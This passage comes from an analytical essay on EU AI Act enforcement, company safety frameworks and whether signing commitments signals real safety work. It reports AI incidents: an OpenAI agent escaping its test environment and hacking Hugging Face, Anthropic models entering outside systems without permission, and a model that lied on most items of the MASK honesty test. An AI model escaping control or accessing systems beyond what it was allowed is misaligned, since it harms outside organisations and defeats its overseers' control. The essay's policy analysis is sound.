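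Companies could sign the code and still press for changes to the rules. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow innovation, and Mistral signed although it had joined Airbus and BNP Paribas in calling for a two-year delay to the rules. Meta refused to sign, and 14 months later its chief executive was circulating a text of his own in Washington. This is consistent with a preference for writing its own rules, which a safety-committed developer could share. On this evidence, Meta's refusal is a better indication of its attitude to European regulation than of its safety work.

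### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which raised the stakes for both signatories and refusers. It can evaluate models, restrict market access and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, 3% is €600 million, well above the $240 million penalty that deterred the opportunist in the running example. A fine that large could help separate safety-committed developers from opportunists if the Commission were likely to detect a breach.

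The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, sent its first requests for information on August 24. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office expected providers to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Developers of the most advanced models got extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not say which companies received the requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

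In October Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked for more information because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission also wanted to know how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

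Signing has therefore not protected companies from questions after an incident. It is harder to say whether signing reduces scrutiny when there has been no incident, since outsiders cannot see how the AI Office treats the companies that refused. The Office may also lack the staff to scrutinise many companies. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). An open letter that Uuk summarises warns that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

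### Safety frameworks that companies wrote and rewrote

Outsiders can learn more from a published safety framework than from a signature, because a framework can contain specific promises. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the main American developers promised to set risk thresholds and to say what they would do if a model crossed them. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy, Google its Frontier Safety Framework and xAI its Risk Management Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to these documents and apparent breaches of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a case from each company.

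xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company replied that the threshold did not apply to a model for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the European code, so a signature on safety rules did not guarantee that a company would interpret its own rules strictly.

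OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classed it as highly capable in cybersecurity, which under its framework should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently for long periods. Outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found the wording clear.

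Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially improved a model's performance. On February 12, 2026, it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied to the new version, then that it had run further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week later it published a separate report for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gallagher suspects was already running in Deep Think.

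In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

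Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the law. Gallagher finds it much thinner than Anthropic's scaling policy, because it defines levels of risk without committing the company to any particular safeguard. An auditor could therefore confirm that Anthropic had kept its legal promises without learning much about its safety work.

An opportunist has less reason to drop a promise than a developer that means to keep it, so a company that drops one is not necessarily an opportunist. Suppose a promise to pause if a model crosses a set threshold brings a developer $30 million of business. Its next model has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, and a pause would cost $500 million. A developer that means to keep the promise expects to lose $50 million from pausing, more than the promise brings in, so on commercial grounds it withdraws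 the promise. An opportunist would leave the promise in place and deny that the model had crossed the threshold. If outsiders catch a quarter of false denials and each one caught costs $1 million, the promise costs the opportunist $25,000 on average.

If the promise instead brought in $60 million, the sincere developer would keep its promise, but a false denial would have to cost more than $2.4 billion to make the opportunist withdraw. Regulators can at least see from a public revision what the company no longer promises, whereas they have to discover it themselves if the company reads an unchanged rule generously.

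Withdrawing a promise does not show that a company is committed to safety either. Kaplan's argument about competitors is reasonable, because a pause by one company may do little if its rivals continue, but an opportunist could make the same argument. Some revisions also reflect what developers have learned. Dean Ball, who proposed private certifiers for AI, argues that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to settle on the best standards now, and companies that write their own standards face the same difficulty.

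### Steps that cost something

Anthropic took a more expensive step two months after the accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

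Outsiders can only guess what the delay cost. If the new model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year, a six-week delay would postpone about $1.2 billion of sales, and rivals might take some customers permanently. The actual cost could be much lower, because smaller-scale research continued and the company might have started late anyway.

A delay comes closer to meeting the single-crossing condition than a signature does, because a committed developer values the security work it does in those weeks, while an opportunist would only lose time. But looking responsible can also bring a very large reward. Basu, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. If the delay reassured investors enough to raise that valuation by 0.1%, the company's owners would gain $2 billion, more than the value of the sales the delay postponed,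 so an opportunist about to sell shares might make the same announcement.

In its December response to Amodei's post, the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. This estimate measures the benefit to the public, not what Anthropic gave up, so it does not settle whether the delay was a good signal. It does suggest that one company's restraint gains little time while others continue, as Gan's model of the race would predict.

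The day before the accord, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to Rugaber and colleagues, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". However, Basu notes that on the day of the signing the New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before OpenAI's models first broke into other organisations' systems. A regulator's judgement of the company would have depended on which of these events it knew about.

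### Few companies, few outcomes and changing types

Eight companies are too few for a reliable statistical test, and their choices were not independent, because they negotiate with the same officials, compete for the same customers and watch what the others sign. A rule of thumb based on this record, such as treating a refusal as a warning sign, would rest on one or two cases.

Nobody can yet check, either, whether the companies that signed or delayed went on to have fewer serious incidents, because most of what the public knows about incidents comes from the companies themselves. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models entering outside systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in testing. The other three signatories may have had no such incidents, looked for them less carefully or not disclosed them, so ranking developers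 by the incidents they report would penalise the ones that report honestly.

Competition may also change a developer's type. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard scaling policies that became inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would push even a company founded for safety to put profit first. Anthropic's record in 2026 only partly fits that prediction. In February it gave up its promise to pause, citing its competitors, and in November it delayed a major training run while those competitors carried on. A regulator that had classified Anthropic in February might well have classified it differently in November, although its chief executive had not changed.
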